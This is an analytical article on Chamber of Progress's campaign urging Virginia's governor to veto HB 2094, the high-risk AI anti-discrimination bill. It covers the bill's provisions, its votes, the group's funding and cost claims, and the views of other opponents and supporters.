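# Chamber of Progress's campaign for a veto of Virginia's High-Risk AI Act (HB 2094)

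## The bill and the group that opposed it

In early 2025 Chamber of Progress, an American trade group for technology companies, urged Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, to veto HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act. The Democratic bill addressed discrimination by artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and its rules would have taken effect on July 1, 2026. Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025, his deadline to act.

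### What the bill required

HB 2094 concerned algorithmic discrimination, its drafters' term for unlawful unequal treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, that results from the use of an AI system. The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), classed an AI system as high-risk if its specific purpose was to make a consequential decision by itself or to be a "substantial factor" in one. A consequential decision had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Virginian got schooling, access to employment, a loan or other financial service, health care, housing, insurance, a legal service, a marital status, or parole or other release from custody.

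The drafters defined "substantial factor" narrowly. A system's output counted only if it was the "principal basis" for a decision, meaning that the output was used without human review or involvement "or" without meaningful consideration by a human. The "or" is ambiguous. If either condition is enough, the bill covered a system even when a manager approved every recommendation without looking at it. If both are required, the manager's approval may count as human involvement and exempt the system. Under either reading, the bill did not cover a score that a person really weighed against other evidence, so it applied mostly to decisions that software made alone or nearly alone.

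Legislators also excluded some software from the high-risk category, including software for a narrow procedural task or for a preparatory task ahead of an assessment. They excluded nineteen named technologies as well, among them spreadsheets, spam filters, autonomous vehicles and anti-fraud tools without facial recognition. The nineteen also included chatbots that give information or recommendations, provided that an acceptable use policy forbids discriminatory or unlawful content.

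The bill set duties for developers, who build or substantially modify high-risk AI systems, and for deployers, who use them to make consequential decisions. Both had to use reasonable care to protect Virginians from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers' other duties were mainly to give deployers and other developers, but not the public, documents covering the system's intended uses, its known limitations and discrimination risks, a summary of how its performance was evaluated, the steps taken to reduce the risks, and instructions for use and monitoring. The documents had to contain enough information for a deployer to write its own impact assessment, but could leave out trade secrets. Developers had 90 days to update them after a substantial modification. Developers of high-risk generative systems, which produce synthetic images, audio or video,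 also had to make that output detectable, with exceptions.

The bill required a deployer to have a risk management policy before using a high-risk AI system. The policy had to be reasonable by the standards of a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The deployer also had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, data, outputs, performance and discrimination risks, before first using the system and again before putting a significant update to use. When the system interacted with people, the deployer had to tell them so and explain what decision was at stake and which of their attributes the system measured. It also had to make available a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination.

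Someone who received an adverse decision could get a statement of the main reasons, including how much the system had contributed and where its data came from. The deployer also had to offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where technically reasonable and practicable. These requirements applied only if the decision was based on personal data beyond what the person had supplied directly.

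If the attorney general sued a company that had complied with the bill, the court would have presumed that the company used reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The court would also have presumed that a company met the bill's related requirements if it conformed to the NIST framework or to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company that already followed one of these frameworks would therefore have started with a good part of the work done, which matters for any estimate of the bill's cost.

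### Exemptions and enforcement

The exemptions greatly narrowed the range of decisions the bill covered. Banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders automatically satisfied the bill if a state or federal regulator already supervised them under guidance that applied to high-risk AI. Insurers supervised by Virginia's State Corporation Commission were mostly exempt. So were telehealth providers, and so were health care bodies covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA when a clinician had to act on the system's recommendation. The definition of "person" excluded governments, so a state parole board would not have been a deployer, although parole is first on the list of consequential decisions. A general clause also protected a company's ability to provide a product or service that a consumer specifically requests, and a lender or landlord might have tried to interpret it very broadly.

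In *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a consumer privacy group, called the bill almost meaningless in practice. That reading is probably too harsh. A company relying on an exemption would have had to prove that it qualified, and the closing section required courts to interpret exemptions narrowly and consumers' rights broadly. Still, the bill would probably have had most of its effect in hiring, private schooling and much of rental housing.

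Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. People who believed that a system had wronged them could not sue under it, but they kept any claims they had under existing law. The attorney general could demand documents, ask a court to order a violation stopped, and seek a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, or between $1,000 and $10,000 for a willful one, plus legal costs. Each violation counted separately, but the bill did not define what counted as one violation. The maximum penalty for a non-willful failure to complete an impact assessment would be $1,000 if the failure counted as one violation, but $500,000 if it counted once for each of 500 people the system evaluated.

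Before going to court, the attorney general had to consult the company on whether it could correct the violation. If it could, the attorney general could, but did not have to, allow 45 days for the correction, after considering factors such as the company's size, the number of violations and the likelihood of injury to the public. A company had a defense if it discovered the violation itself, fixed it within 45 days, notified the attorney general with evidence that it had mitigated any harm, and otherwise complied with the bill.

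### A hiring example

Suppose a furniture retailer in Richmond buys software to screen applicants for warehouse jobs. The software scores each résumé and rejects everyone below a cutoff, and nobody at the retailer looks at the rejections. Under the bill, the vendor is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. The vendor hands over its documentation, including what it knows about problems such as lower scores for older applicants. The retailer adopts a risk management policy and writes an impact assessment from the vendor's material before switching the software on.

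Now the retailer rejects a 58-year-old applicant. It owes the applicant an explanation, an opportunity for correction and an appeal if the software used a purchased background file as well as the résumé, but not if it used only the résumé, because then the applicant supplied all the data. It is less clear whether the retailer should have notified the applicant beforehand, since that duty arose when a system was used "to interact with a consumer", and software that scores résumés in the background arguably does not interact with anyone. If a recruiter reads each résumé and seriously considers the score alongside it, the software is probably not a high-risk system.

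It was unclear whether the bill protected job applicants. Consequential decisions were decisions about a "consumer", defined as a Virginia resident acting only in an individual or household context, and the definition expressly excluded anyone acting in a "commercial or employment context". A job applicant is arguably acting in an employment context. But if applicants were excluded, "access to employment", one of the listed consequential decisions, would cover almost nobody, and courts try not to read a statute in a way that leaves some of its words without effect. The instruction to construe consumers' rights broadly also supports covering applicants. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm for employers, concluded that applicants were "ostensibly" covered, and that qualified conclusion seems about right. A current employee denied a promotion by software has a much weaker case, since that person already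 has access to employment and is plainly acting in an employment context.

### From filing to veto

Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat and the bill's chief patron, filed it on January 7, 2025. The version that came out of the first House committee on January 27, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), was stricter than the final one in several places. To earn the rebuttable presumption, a deployer had to comply and also use a system that an independent third party from the attorney general's list had audited for bias and governance. The duty to mark synthetic content applied to developers of generative AI generally. Developers also had to summarize how they had checked their data sources for bias, and the bill had a separate category for "integrators", firms that build someone else's high-risk system into their own software.

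The final text dropped all of that and limited the developer's duty of care to risks from "intended and contracted uses". One edit did not help companies: the final text still used the term "significant update", the event that triggers a new impact assessment, but no longer included the January version's definition. In *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025), lawyers at Faegre Drinker, a firm that advises businesses, judged the bill similar to Colorado's 2024 AI law but narrower and friendlier to industry.

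The votes were close throughout. The January 27 committee vote was 12 to 10, with every Democrat in favor and every Republican against, as the roll call in Plural Policy's *Vote on HB 2094* (2025) shows. The rest of the path is in the legislative tracker Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025):

| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | House Appropriations Committee reports a new substitute | 12–10 |
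| February 4 | House passes the bill | 51–47 |
| February 12 | Senate technology committee reports its own substitute | 9–3, with 3 abstentions |
| February 19 | Senate passes the bill | 21–19 |
| February 20 | House accepts the Senate's version | 52–46 |
| March 11 | Bill goes to the governor, with a deadline of March 24 | – |
| March 24 | Youngkin vetoes the bill | – |
| April 2 | House sustains the veto | – |

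Overriding a veto in Virginia takes two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, and the bill had never come near that level of support. Youngkin's decision was therefore final in practice, which explains why the lobbying in March was aimed only at him.

### Chamber of Progress

Adam Kovacevich launched Chamber of Progress in March 2021. The group is separate from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a much older business lobby. Kovacevich had worked for Democrats on Capitol Hill, led Google's policy and external affairs team, and then run government relations at the scooter company Lime, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). InfluenceWatch, a database of advocacy groups run by the conservative Capital Research Center, says he worked for Representative Cal Dooley and Senator Joe Lieberman, and describes the group's purpose as communicating industry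 interests to Democratic lawmakers.

Technology companies fund Chamber of Progress. Its first partners included Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Uber, DoorDash and Zillow. In October 2025, *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (Dayen, 2025) reported that the partners included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Airbnb, Amazon, Apple, Coinbase, Google, Intuit, Midjourney, Nvidia, Ripple and Uber, and that Facebook's owner Meta and Twitter were past partners. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) had named Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Apple and Amazon as members that August. Both lists date from some months after the veto, so they are good but imperfect evidence of who was funding the group in March. Dayen reports, from the group's tax returns, that its revenue was $29.9 million in 2022 and $8.6 million in 2023.

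Chamber of Progress calls itself a center-left coalition that wants everyone to benefit from technology and the industry to operate "responsibly and fairly". In National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*, a profile in the group's own words, it also says that its corporate partners have no vote on or veto over its positions, and that it keeps to its principles when partners disagree. Kovacevich told Axios at the group's launch that partners would not sit on its board either.

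Jane Chung of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has called Chamber of Progress a front group for corporate interests. In April 2021 the left-leaning magazine Mother Jones described its apparent strategy as backing parts of the Democratic agenda to fend off tech regulation. The Washington Times (2021) reported that some opponents of the big technology companies, on both the left and the right, saw the coalition as a new guise for industry lobbying. Dayen points to leaked emails that show coordination between Google and the group, and to several colleagues and board members who had worked with Kovacevich at Google.

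The term "front group" fits Chamber of Progress poorly if it means an organization that hides its backers, because the group has named its corporate partners since its launch. But the rule about votes limits the partners' influence less than the group suggests, because a company hardly needs a vote in an organization it can stop funding. The partners had a clear interest in HB 2094, since they include firms that develop AI systems and firms that could use them to make decisions about people. However, none of the evidence about Google concerns Virginia, and a shared interest does not prove that any partner directed the campaign.

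The campaign was politically odd. Chamber of Progress, which presents itself as center-left and is led by a career Democrat, was asking a Republican governor to veto a bill that Democrats had written and moved through committee without any Republican votes. Kovacevich (2025) made the request publicly in *Virginia leads the country in tech talent*, published in the Virginia news outlet Cardinal News on March 19, five days before the deadline.

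## Chamber of Progress's case against the bill

Chamber of Progress opposed HB 2094 while the House was still considering it. Brianna January, who handles the group's relations with state and local governments in the Northeast, submitted written comments, listed in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for* HB 2094. Her comments probably date from late January, because another trade group addressed its comment there to the chair of the Appropriations Committee, which approved the bill on January 31.

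In February the group wrote a letter asking for a veto. The same month, according to the trade publication CIO Dive, it produced an economic analysis that estimated the cost of complying with the bill at $290 million. In a March 19 article in Cardinal News, Kovacevich wrote that 330,000 Virginians depended on a tech sector valued at $21 billion, and warned that the bill could turn the state "from an AI hub into a ghost town". After the veto on March 24, Brianna January again called AI key to Virginia's economic future.

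Kovacevich made five arguments, about cost, existing law, startups, the courts and Colorado. They are not equally good.

### The $290 million estimate

Kovacevich wrote that compliance could cost Virginia's "AI stakeholders" $290 million, and that each model update would add to that cost. He is right that compliance and updates cost money, since someone has to write the documents and assessments and revise them when a system changes. But he did not show how the $290 million was calculated, so readers could not check it.

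The group did show its working for a similar bill in Maryland. In Chamber of Progress' *Please oppose SB 936 and protect AI innovation in Maryland* (2025), a letter of February 27, Brianna January took an estimate of the whole U.S. AI market, multiplied it by Maryland's share of the country's AI-related web searches, and treated 17.22% of the result as the cost of compliance. The two Virginia figures in Kovacevich's article, a $1.71 billion AI sector and a $290 million cost, fit the same method:

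| Step | Maryland, as the group calculated it | Virginia, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. AI market, 2025 | $66.2 billion | $66.2 billion |
| State's share of AI searches | 2.50% | about 2.58% (implied) |
| State's AI market | $1.66 billion | $1.71 billion (Kovacevich's figure) |
| Compliance cost as a share of that market | 17.22% | 17.22% |
| Result | about $285 million | about $294 million (Kovacevich gave $290 million) |

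The match is close enough that the group very probably used the same method for both states. If so, the most alarming comparison that can be drawn from Kovacevich's article, a compliance cost equal to about 17% of Virginia's AI sector, is a percentage the analyst assumed at the start rather than a finding about Virginia.

That percentage comes from a study of the European Union's proposed AI Act, which the Brussels research institute CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission. CEPS had already objected to this use of it in 2021, when the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, apparently multiplied the 17% by all European AI investment and got a cost of more than €30 billion. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) called the result grossly exaggerated because the cost applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total,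 and the full 17% applied only to companies that met none of the requirements already. Tech Monitor reported that a Commission official also called the think tank's figures "largely overstated".

Chamber of Progress repeated both mistakes in Maryland more than three years later. Correcting only the first would cut the Virginia figure from $290 million to about $29 million. That assumes 10% of AI systems are high-risk, and the share may have been lower because HB 2094 defined them narrowly. The analyst also applied a percentage of the cost of building an AI system to the size of a market, which is a different quantity. The European percentage includes work on training data, human oversight and accuracy that HB 2094 mostly did not require.

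The search data are weak too. *The U.S. States & Cities Most Interested in AI*, by the creative services company Superside, counts searches for 79 AI-related keywords and questions. People who look up a chatbot are not necessarily spending money on AI, let alone buying software to screen tenants. The paper also reports searches per 10,000 people, which an analyst has to weight by population to get a state's share of the national total. Virginia has about 40% more people than Maryland, yet Chamber of Progress's estimates of the two states' AI markets are almost the same. For that to be right, Marylanders would have to make roughly 180 AI searches per 10,000 people a month, compared with 135 in Virginia and 147 in California. Perhaps they do, but it seems at least as likely that the analyst skipped the weighting.

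Some of the errors understate the cost. A vendor that sells hiring software nationally would have had to document the whole product to comply, and the cost would not have been proportional to Virginia's share of the market. The European percentage also relates to the cost of building a system, whereas HB 2094 required every deployer to write its own assessment. So $29 million is not a reliable estimate either. The evidence supports only the conclusion that $290 million has no sound basis and is probably much too high.

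The claim about updates is even weaker. In Maryland the group assumed that the entire cost would recur whenever all models were updated, which implies that companies could reuse none of their earlier work. HB 2094 required a new impact assessment only for a significant update, and Ogletree Deakins noted that one assessment could cover several comparable systems.

Other cost estimates were no better supported. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy, a free-market think tank, predicted in *Virginia Bill Could Cripple AI Innovation, Putting U.S. Behind China, Warns VIPP* (2025) that the bill would cost a small business $10,000 to $500,000 a year and a large corporation possibly more than $10 million. It gave no method, and the small-business range is so wide that almost any outcome would fit it. The predictions are also hard to reconcile with the $290 million figure, because 29 large corporations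 paying $10 million each would account for all of it, leaving nothing for small businesses' costs.

After the veto, *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (National Law Review, 2025), a law-firm note, attributed an estimate of "nearly $30 million" to unnamed industry analysts. *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (Dissent, 2025), a repost of a note from the law firm Jackson Lewis, gives the same figure, again without a source. The figure may be a separate estimate or $290 million with a misplaced decimal point. Its closeness to the corrected figure of $29 million is probably a coincidence.

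Renee Ding, who manages a fund supporting Democratic candidates, replied to Kovacevich in Cardinal News that the industry's figures were "not just inflated" but "border on fraud". Ding was right to distrust the figures but did not identify any errors or offer an alternative estimate. The charge of near-fraud goes too far, because in Maryland the group named its sources and set out each step, so readers can find the mistakes. Careless advocacy seems a better description, though the group had less excuse for misusing the 17% figure after CEPS had publicly corrected the same error.

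One problem with the ghost town warning is that moving out of Virginia would not have freed a company from the bill. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025) explained that the bill's duties extended to any deployer doing business in Virginia. An employer based in Maryland would have had the same duties when it screened Virginians for jobs in Richmond, while a data center in Virginia would not have become a deployer merely by running other companies' software. Companies might still have stopped offering some products to Virginians, or taken the law as a sign of worse to come, but those risks are much smaller than the loss of an industry.

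### Existing civil rights law

Kovacevich argued that because bias exists offline as well as online, Virginia should rely on general civil rights law and hold AI to the same standard as everything else. His argument contains a good principle. An applicant rejected for being too old is no better off if a manager made the decision than if software did, but HB 2094 would have required an assessment only for the software.

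The group had pressed the point further with a Colorado task force. In Chamber of Progress' *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), it warned that special scrutiny of online behavior gives companies an opening to discriminate offline instead. (The letter bears the date December 17, 2025, but an archived copy dates from January 6, 2025, so the group evidently sent it in December 2024.)

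Existing law does apply to algorithms. In 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act of 1968 over how Facebook's software delivered housing ads. After the Virginia veto, a law firm reminded companies in National Law Review that they could still be liable if an AI tool produced biased hiring decisions. HB 2094 would mostly have added duties to look for discrimination that was already unlawful and to keep records.

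The need for those records depends on how easily anyone can detect the discrimination without them, and Brianna January weakened her own side's case on this point. She argued that it is often difficult to tell whether discrimination comes from a system's training data or from the person who signs off on its decision, according to Andrews in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*. In the Maryland letter, she added that it is not always possible to determine who is responsible.

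If she is right, it is harder than it sounds to "just enforce the laws already on the books", as Kovacevich put it, because rejected applicants can't see the software's results for everyone else. HB 2094 would have let the attorney general demand the vendor's account of known risks and the employer's impact assessment, and compare them.

A person can claim disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice hurts one group more than another, without explaining how the bias got into the software. Statistics on who passed and who failed may be enough, together with proof of which practice caused the gap, but the company usually holds those statistics. The difficulty of tracing bias could also support Chamber of Progress's position, since it seems unfair to blame a developer for a result whose cause nobody can identify. HB 2094's reasonable-care standard addressed that concern fairly well.

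Kovacevich also asked Virginia to "strengthen existing civil rights laws", which goes beyond enforcing them as they stand, but he proposed no amendment. In its slightly more specific Colorado letter, the group conceded that existing protections might have "algorithmic loopholes" and asked legislators to close them sector by sector. The group drafted no such proposal for Virginia, where it would have been a serious alternative to HB 2094.

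The privacy group EPIC shared industry's demand for equal treatment but drew the opposite conclusion and wanted a stronger bill. In *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025), EPIC complained that legislators had failed to treat algorithmic discrimination as harmful in the same way as other discrimination.

### Startups and large firms

Kovacevich wrote that Google or Nvidia might not notice the expense, but it could devastate a startup, so the bill would increase the lead of the largest companies. This is the best of the five arguments. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company with ten employees needs a risk management policy just as a company with ten thousand does, but has fewer sales to pay for it. CEPS, which thought others had exaggerated the costs, still estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality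 management system in the EU proposal. HB 2094 did not require that system, but its costs would also have been harder for small companies to bear.

Support also came from Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, who was responsible for enforcing that state's AI law and had no obvious reason to help the industry. Two months after Kovacevich's article, Weiser (2025) said in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* that impact assessments can be costly and that startups should be exempt. He suggested exempting companies no more than five years old that had raised no more than $10 million and had revenue of no more than $5 million.

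Colorado's 2024 law exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from risk assessments, according to S&P Global. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line* contrasted this exemption with Virginia's bill, which did not count a deployer's size in judging whether its risk policy was reasonable. A small Virginia employer that used screening software would therefore have had the same basic duties as a large one. Kovacevich could have emphasized this difference much more than he did.

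The bill's reliance on recognized standards reduced the problem but did not remove it. A startup could have adopted the NIST framework, which is free, instead of paying lawyers to write a policy. But a large company is more likely to have adopted such a framework already, so the presumption would have saved it more work. Small deployers could also have used their vendors' documentation. A startup whose product did not make consequential decisions would have had almost nothing to do.

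The argument that the bill would hurt startups more than large companies does not fit well with the $290 million estimate. If compliance always costs 17.22% of an AI budget, startups and large companies bear the same proportional burden. For startups to bear a larger one, costs would have to be largely fixed, and a flat percentage would be the wrong way to calculate them.

Chamber of Progress's funding is a reason to give more weight to Weiser's view than to Kovacevich's. Google and Nvidia, Kovacevich's examples of companies that might welcome weaker competition, both backed the group later in 2025. It would be strange for them to fund a campaign against a law that gave them an advantage, unless they expected the law to hurt them more than it helped. This does not refute the argument, especially since Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, was also a backer.

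### The courts

Kovacevich called HB 2094 "likely to be dismantled in the courts" and said that defending it would waste public money. He named no constitutional provision, precedent or expected plaintiff, so his prediction is hard to assess.

The Maryland letter comes closest to making a legal argument. Brianna January objected that impact assessments would make companies disclose sensitive business practices to the government, and wrote that such disclosure must serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored. Those are the requirements of strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. She did not explain why a court would apply that test to business records about hiring or lending software, and a court might well have chosen a more lenient one.

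Later events in Colorado partly support the prediction. Elon Musk's company xAI and the U.S. Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 law, and a federal court suspended its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026, *AI Regulatory Roundup*). Both sides had requested the suspension, and the court did not rule on whether the law was valid. A similar Virginia law would probably have attracted a similar lawsuit, but it is unknown whether the law would have survived.

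The only official estimate of the bill's cost to taxpayers is small. The attorney general's office estimated that it would need at least two more lawyers and a senior paralegal or investigator, at $425,475 a year from fiscal year 2027, according to the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025). That figure covers enforcing the bill but not defending it in a constitutional case, for which Kovacevich gave no estimate.

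### Colorado

Colorado was the only state with a broad law like HB 2094, and Kovacevich argued that the state already regretted passing it. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had signed the law in 2024 with open reservations about its "complex compliance regime" (Rogers 2025), and by March 2025 Colorado legislators were considering changes. Ding, by contrast, called the law "a strong precedent" for balancing technological progress with public safety, although it had not yet taken effect.

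Kovacevich did not mention that Chamber of Progress had helped create the pressure he described. In its December 2024 letter, the group told Colorado's task force that the law was deeply flawed and asked for a delay and sector-specific rules. The task force's doubts were therefore not wholly independent evidence, although Polis's doubts dated from the day he signed the law.

Kovacevich's forecast proved accurate. Colorado legislators postponed the state's law to June 2026 at a special session in August 2025, according to the fiscal note on the replacement bill, SB 26-189 (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Polis signed that bill on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management programs and extensive assessments, which were also the central duties in HB 2094. If Youngkin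 had signed HB 2094, Virginia would have been about to enforce this model just after Colorado, the first state to adopt it, had abandoned it.

Colorado replaced its 2024 law before enforcing it against anyone, so the state's experience doesn't show that the law damaged its economy. Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a Common Sense Institute projection that the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the law. No one can now test that projection or learn whether the law would have reduced discrimination.

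Lobbying and honest second thoughts probably both contributed to Colorado's repeal of its 2024 AI law. In the Kiowa County Press article *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, a sponsor of the original law blamed spending by its opponents. The replacement was almost identical to a draft from a group that Polis had convened on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and it passed while the federal lawsuit was pending. But Weiser and Polis also had practical objections that were independent of the spending.

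The replacement also counts against Kovacevich's claim that existing law is enough, because Colorado's legislators could have relied on general civil rights law but chose a lighter AI law instead. Developers must still document automated systems that materially influence consequential decisions. Deployers must still notify people, explain adverse outcomes, and let them correct wrong data and request human review. Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told S&P Global (2026) that the new law was unlikely to cover many fewer business uses than the old one, although it demanded less of the companies it covered.

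## Who else wanted the bill stopped, and who wanted it signed

At least four organizations besides Chamber of Progress asked Youngkin to veto the bill: the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the R Street Institute, NetChoice and ALEC Action. All of them thought it regulated too much. Several consumer groups also opposed the bill, but because they thought it didn't regulate enough. Its supporters included a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, representatives of the broadband industry, and Maldonado.

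### The other requests for a veto

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Youngkin on February 19, a day before the House gave the bill its final approval. Jordan Crenshaw, who signed the letter, supported the bill's goal but argued that lawmakers should rely on existing law first and add rules only where it fell short. He complained that the legislature had not reviewed which harms Virginia law already covered, and that the bill did not fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act, a state law against discrimination. Crenshaw had asked for the same review on January 27, in a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) to a House subcommittee.

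Crenshaw's point about the Human Rights Act is more specific than Kovacevich's general appeal to civil rights law, but Crenshaw named no provision that conflicted with the bill. A direct conflict is hard to find because HB 2094 concerned discrimination that was already unlawful and left existing claims in place. Overlap was a more realistic problem, since one hiring tool could have led to cases under two statutes with different legal tests.

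Crenshaw was right that the bill lacked explicit relief for small businesses. He compared it with Virginia's consumer privacy law, which exempts companies that handle relatively few residents' data. His statistic that 98% of small businesses use AI is much less useful, because it covers any tool that is "in some way AI-enabled", and very few such tools decide who gets a job or a loan.

Adam Thierer and Robert Melvin of the R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, wrote to Youngkin on February 20 that the bill ran counter to President Trump's January order on AI and to Vice President Vance's warning in Paris against excessive regulation. Kovacevich did not make this argument in his article, though it was an obvious one to make to a Republican governor. Thierer and Melvin also warned of frivolous litigation, a weak objection because only the attorney general could enforce the bill.

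Their main addition was the claim that HB 2094 built on the European Union's "failed regulatory model". NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, made the same comparison in its letter. Laura Caroli examined it after the veto in CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What’s Next*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Her comparison with the EU's AI Act shows how much lighter the Virginia bill was:

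| | EU AI Act | HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | almost 90,000 words | about 6,000 words |
| Technical requirements for each high-risk system | 9 | none |
| Obligations on developers | 10 | 2 |
| Obligations on deployers | 4 | 3 |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the high-risk rules | €15 million | $10,000 per violation |

Caroli found that the bill borrowed from the EU's AI Act. Four of the bill's exclusions from the high-risk category match the EU's, and both laws give legal weight to technical standards, but these features made compliance easier for companies. R Street and NetChoice were right that some of the bill's concepts were European, but wrong to suggest that Virginia companies would face obligations close to Europe's.

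ALEC Action is the advocacy arm of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators. In a February 28 letter signed by Andrew Yates, ALEC Action (2025) objected that the bill's definitions could cover nearly all modern software that uses machine learning or algorithms. Caroli agrees in part, because the bill's definition of AI omitted internationally agreed wording about autonomy and could have included decades-old technology. But the bill's main duties applied only to companies whose systems were high-risk, and the definition of high-risk was narrow.

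Yates also offered a more concrete alternative than Kovacevich had, a model bill inspired by a Utah law under which a state office studies AI policy and agrees to relax some rules for startups while they test products. Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, had recommended Utah's approach in January. That approach might help startups, but it would leave discrimination to existing law.

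### Groups that only commented

The trade groups that commented on the bill on the Virginia House of Delegates comments page did not all want the same thing, and their comments were not necessarily requests for a veto. The Electronic Transactions Association, which represents the payments industry, opposed the bill and asked legislators to remove financial services from the list of consequential decisions. One of its examples, software that categorizes expenses for tax planning, probably fell outside the bill already because it does not decide whether anyone gets a financial service. Legislators kept financial services on the list, but the exemption for supervised lenders gave the association part of what it wanted.

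The Business Software Alliance sent lawmakers a letter on February 12 with what BSA (2025) called "insights from the enterprise software sector". After the veto, BSA (2025) praised legislators for using stakeholders' input and said the bill had "focused on the right set of issues". It thanked Youngkin for his careful consideration but did not say it had asked for a veto. TechNet, another technology trade group, also submitted remarks, but its entry on the comments page gives no position, so it doesn't show that TechNet wanted a veto.

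Stefan Padfield of the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group, objected that the bill's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded efforts to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity. He considered such efforts illegal discrimination. Kovacevich did not make this argument.

### Coordination or parallel action

The public evidence suggests that the bill's opponents acted separately rather than as a coordinated campaign. The three dated letters came within ten days of each other, but the legislature had just passed the bill, so that was the natural time to write. R Street and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had both opposed the bill since January. Their letters and ALEC Action's do not cite Chamber of Progress or its $290 million estimate, which a joint campaign would probably have used. The Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy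 is at risk* (2025) quoted Kovacevich, R Street and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce without mentioning any joint effort.

The closest link is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Yates cited its argument that laws like HB 2094 punish "Little Tech", and the firm was a backer of Chamber of Progress later in 2025. That shows a common source of ideas, and perhaps a common interest, but it doesn't establish a shared plan. Trade groups could have coordinated in private calls, so whether they did remains an open question.

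Chamber of Progress calls itself center-left, but it opposed a bill that every Democrat in both chambers voted for. The roll calls in FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025) show that the only Republican to vote for it was Delegate Baxter Ennis, who voted against the bill on February 4 and for the Senate's version on February 20. The claim of "bipartisan support" in Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) seems to be based on his vote.

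The center-left group and the free-market think tank differed in tone but agreed on the main question of policy. Thierer had warned of a "woke AI train", according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push*, whereas Kovacevich called HB 2094 "undoubtedly well-intentioned". But Thierer told legislators to modify existing laws to cover algorithms, and Kovacevich told them to strengthen existing civil rights laws.

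### Opponents who wanted a stronger bill

Consumer Reports (2025) wrote to a Senate committee on February 11, and EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America wrote jointly to all senators five days later. All three groups wanted the state to regulate AI in important decisions, but they opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. To show why regulation was needed, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports cited a résumé-screening program that had identified having played high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the two best predictors of job performance.

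Gedye's main objection was that companies could exempt themselves from the bill. A developer could market its product as merely "assisting" with decisions, and a deployer could conclude that the output was not the "principal basis" for its decisions. Neither company would then have to make disclosures, so the attorney general would be unlikely to discover that it was wrong. Gedye proposed covering any AI output that assisted in a decision and could change the result.

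She supported the objection with evidence from New York City, whose hiring software law used a similar definition. Cornell University researchers found very low compliance with that law and partly blamed the definition. This is better evidence than either side offered on most other points, but the comparison is imperfect because Virginia's attorney general would at least have had the power to demand documents.

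The groups also objected to the rebuttable presumption that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed the bill's mostly procedural requirements. Existing civil rights laws prohibit discrimination, but HB 2094 required only reasonable care to prevent it. A careful employer whose software discriminated anyway might have violated employment law but not HB 2094. Gedye worried that such cases would confuse juries, and that judges might gradually read the weaker standard into older civil rights laws. Crenshaw had a similar concern about mismatched statutes, but Gedye wanted to solve the problem by banning discriminatory AI tools outright.

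The presumption would have protected companies less than the objection implies, because the attorney general could have rebutted it with evidence. But Gedye made a good argument that without the presumption, the standard of reasonable care could rise as testing for bias became cheaper, whereas a fixed list of procedures might have protected companies that did no more than the list required.

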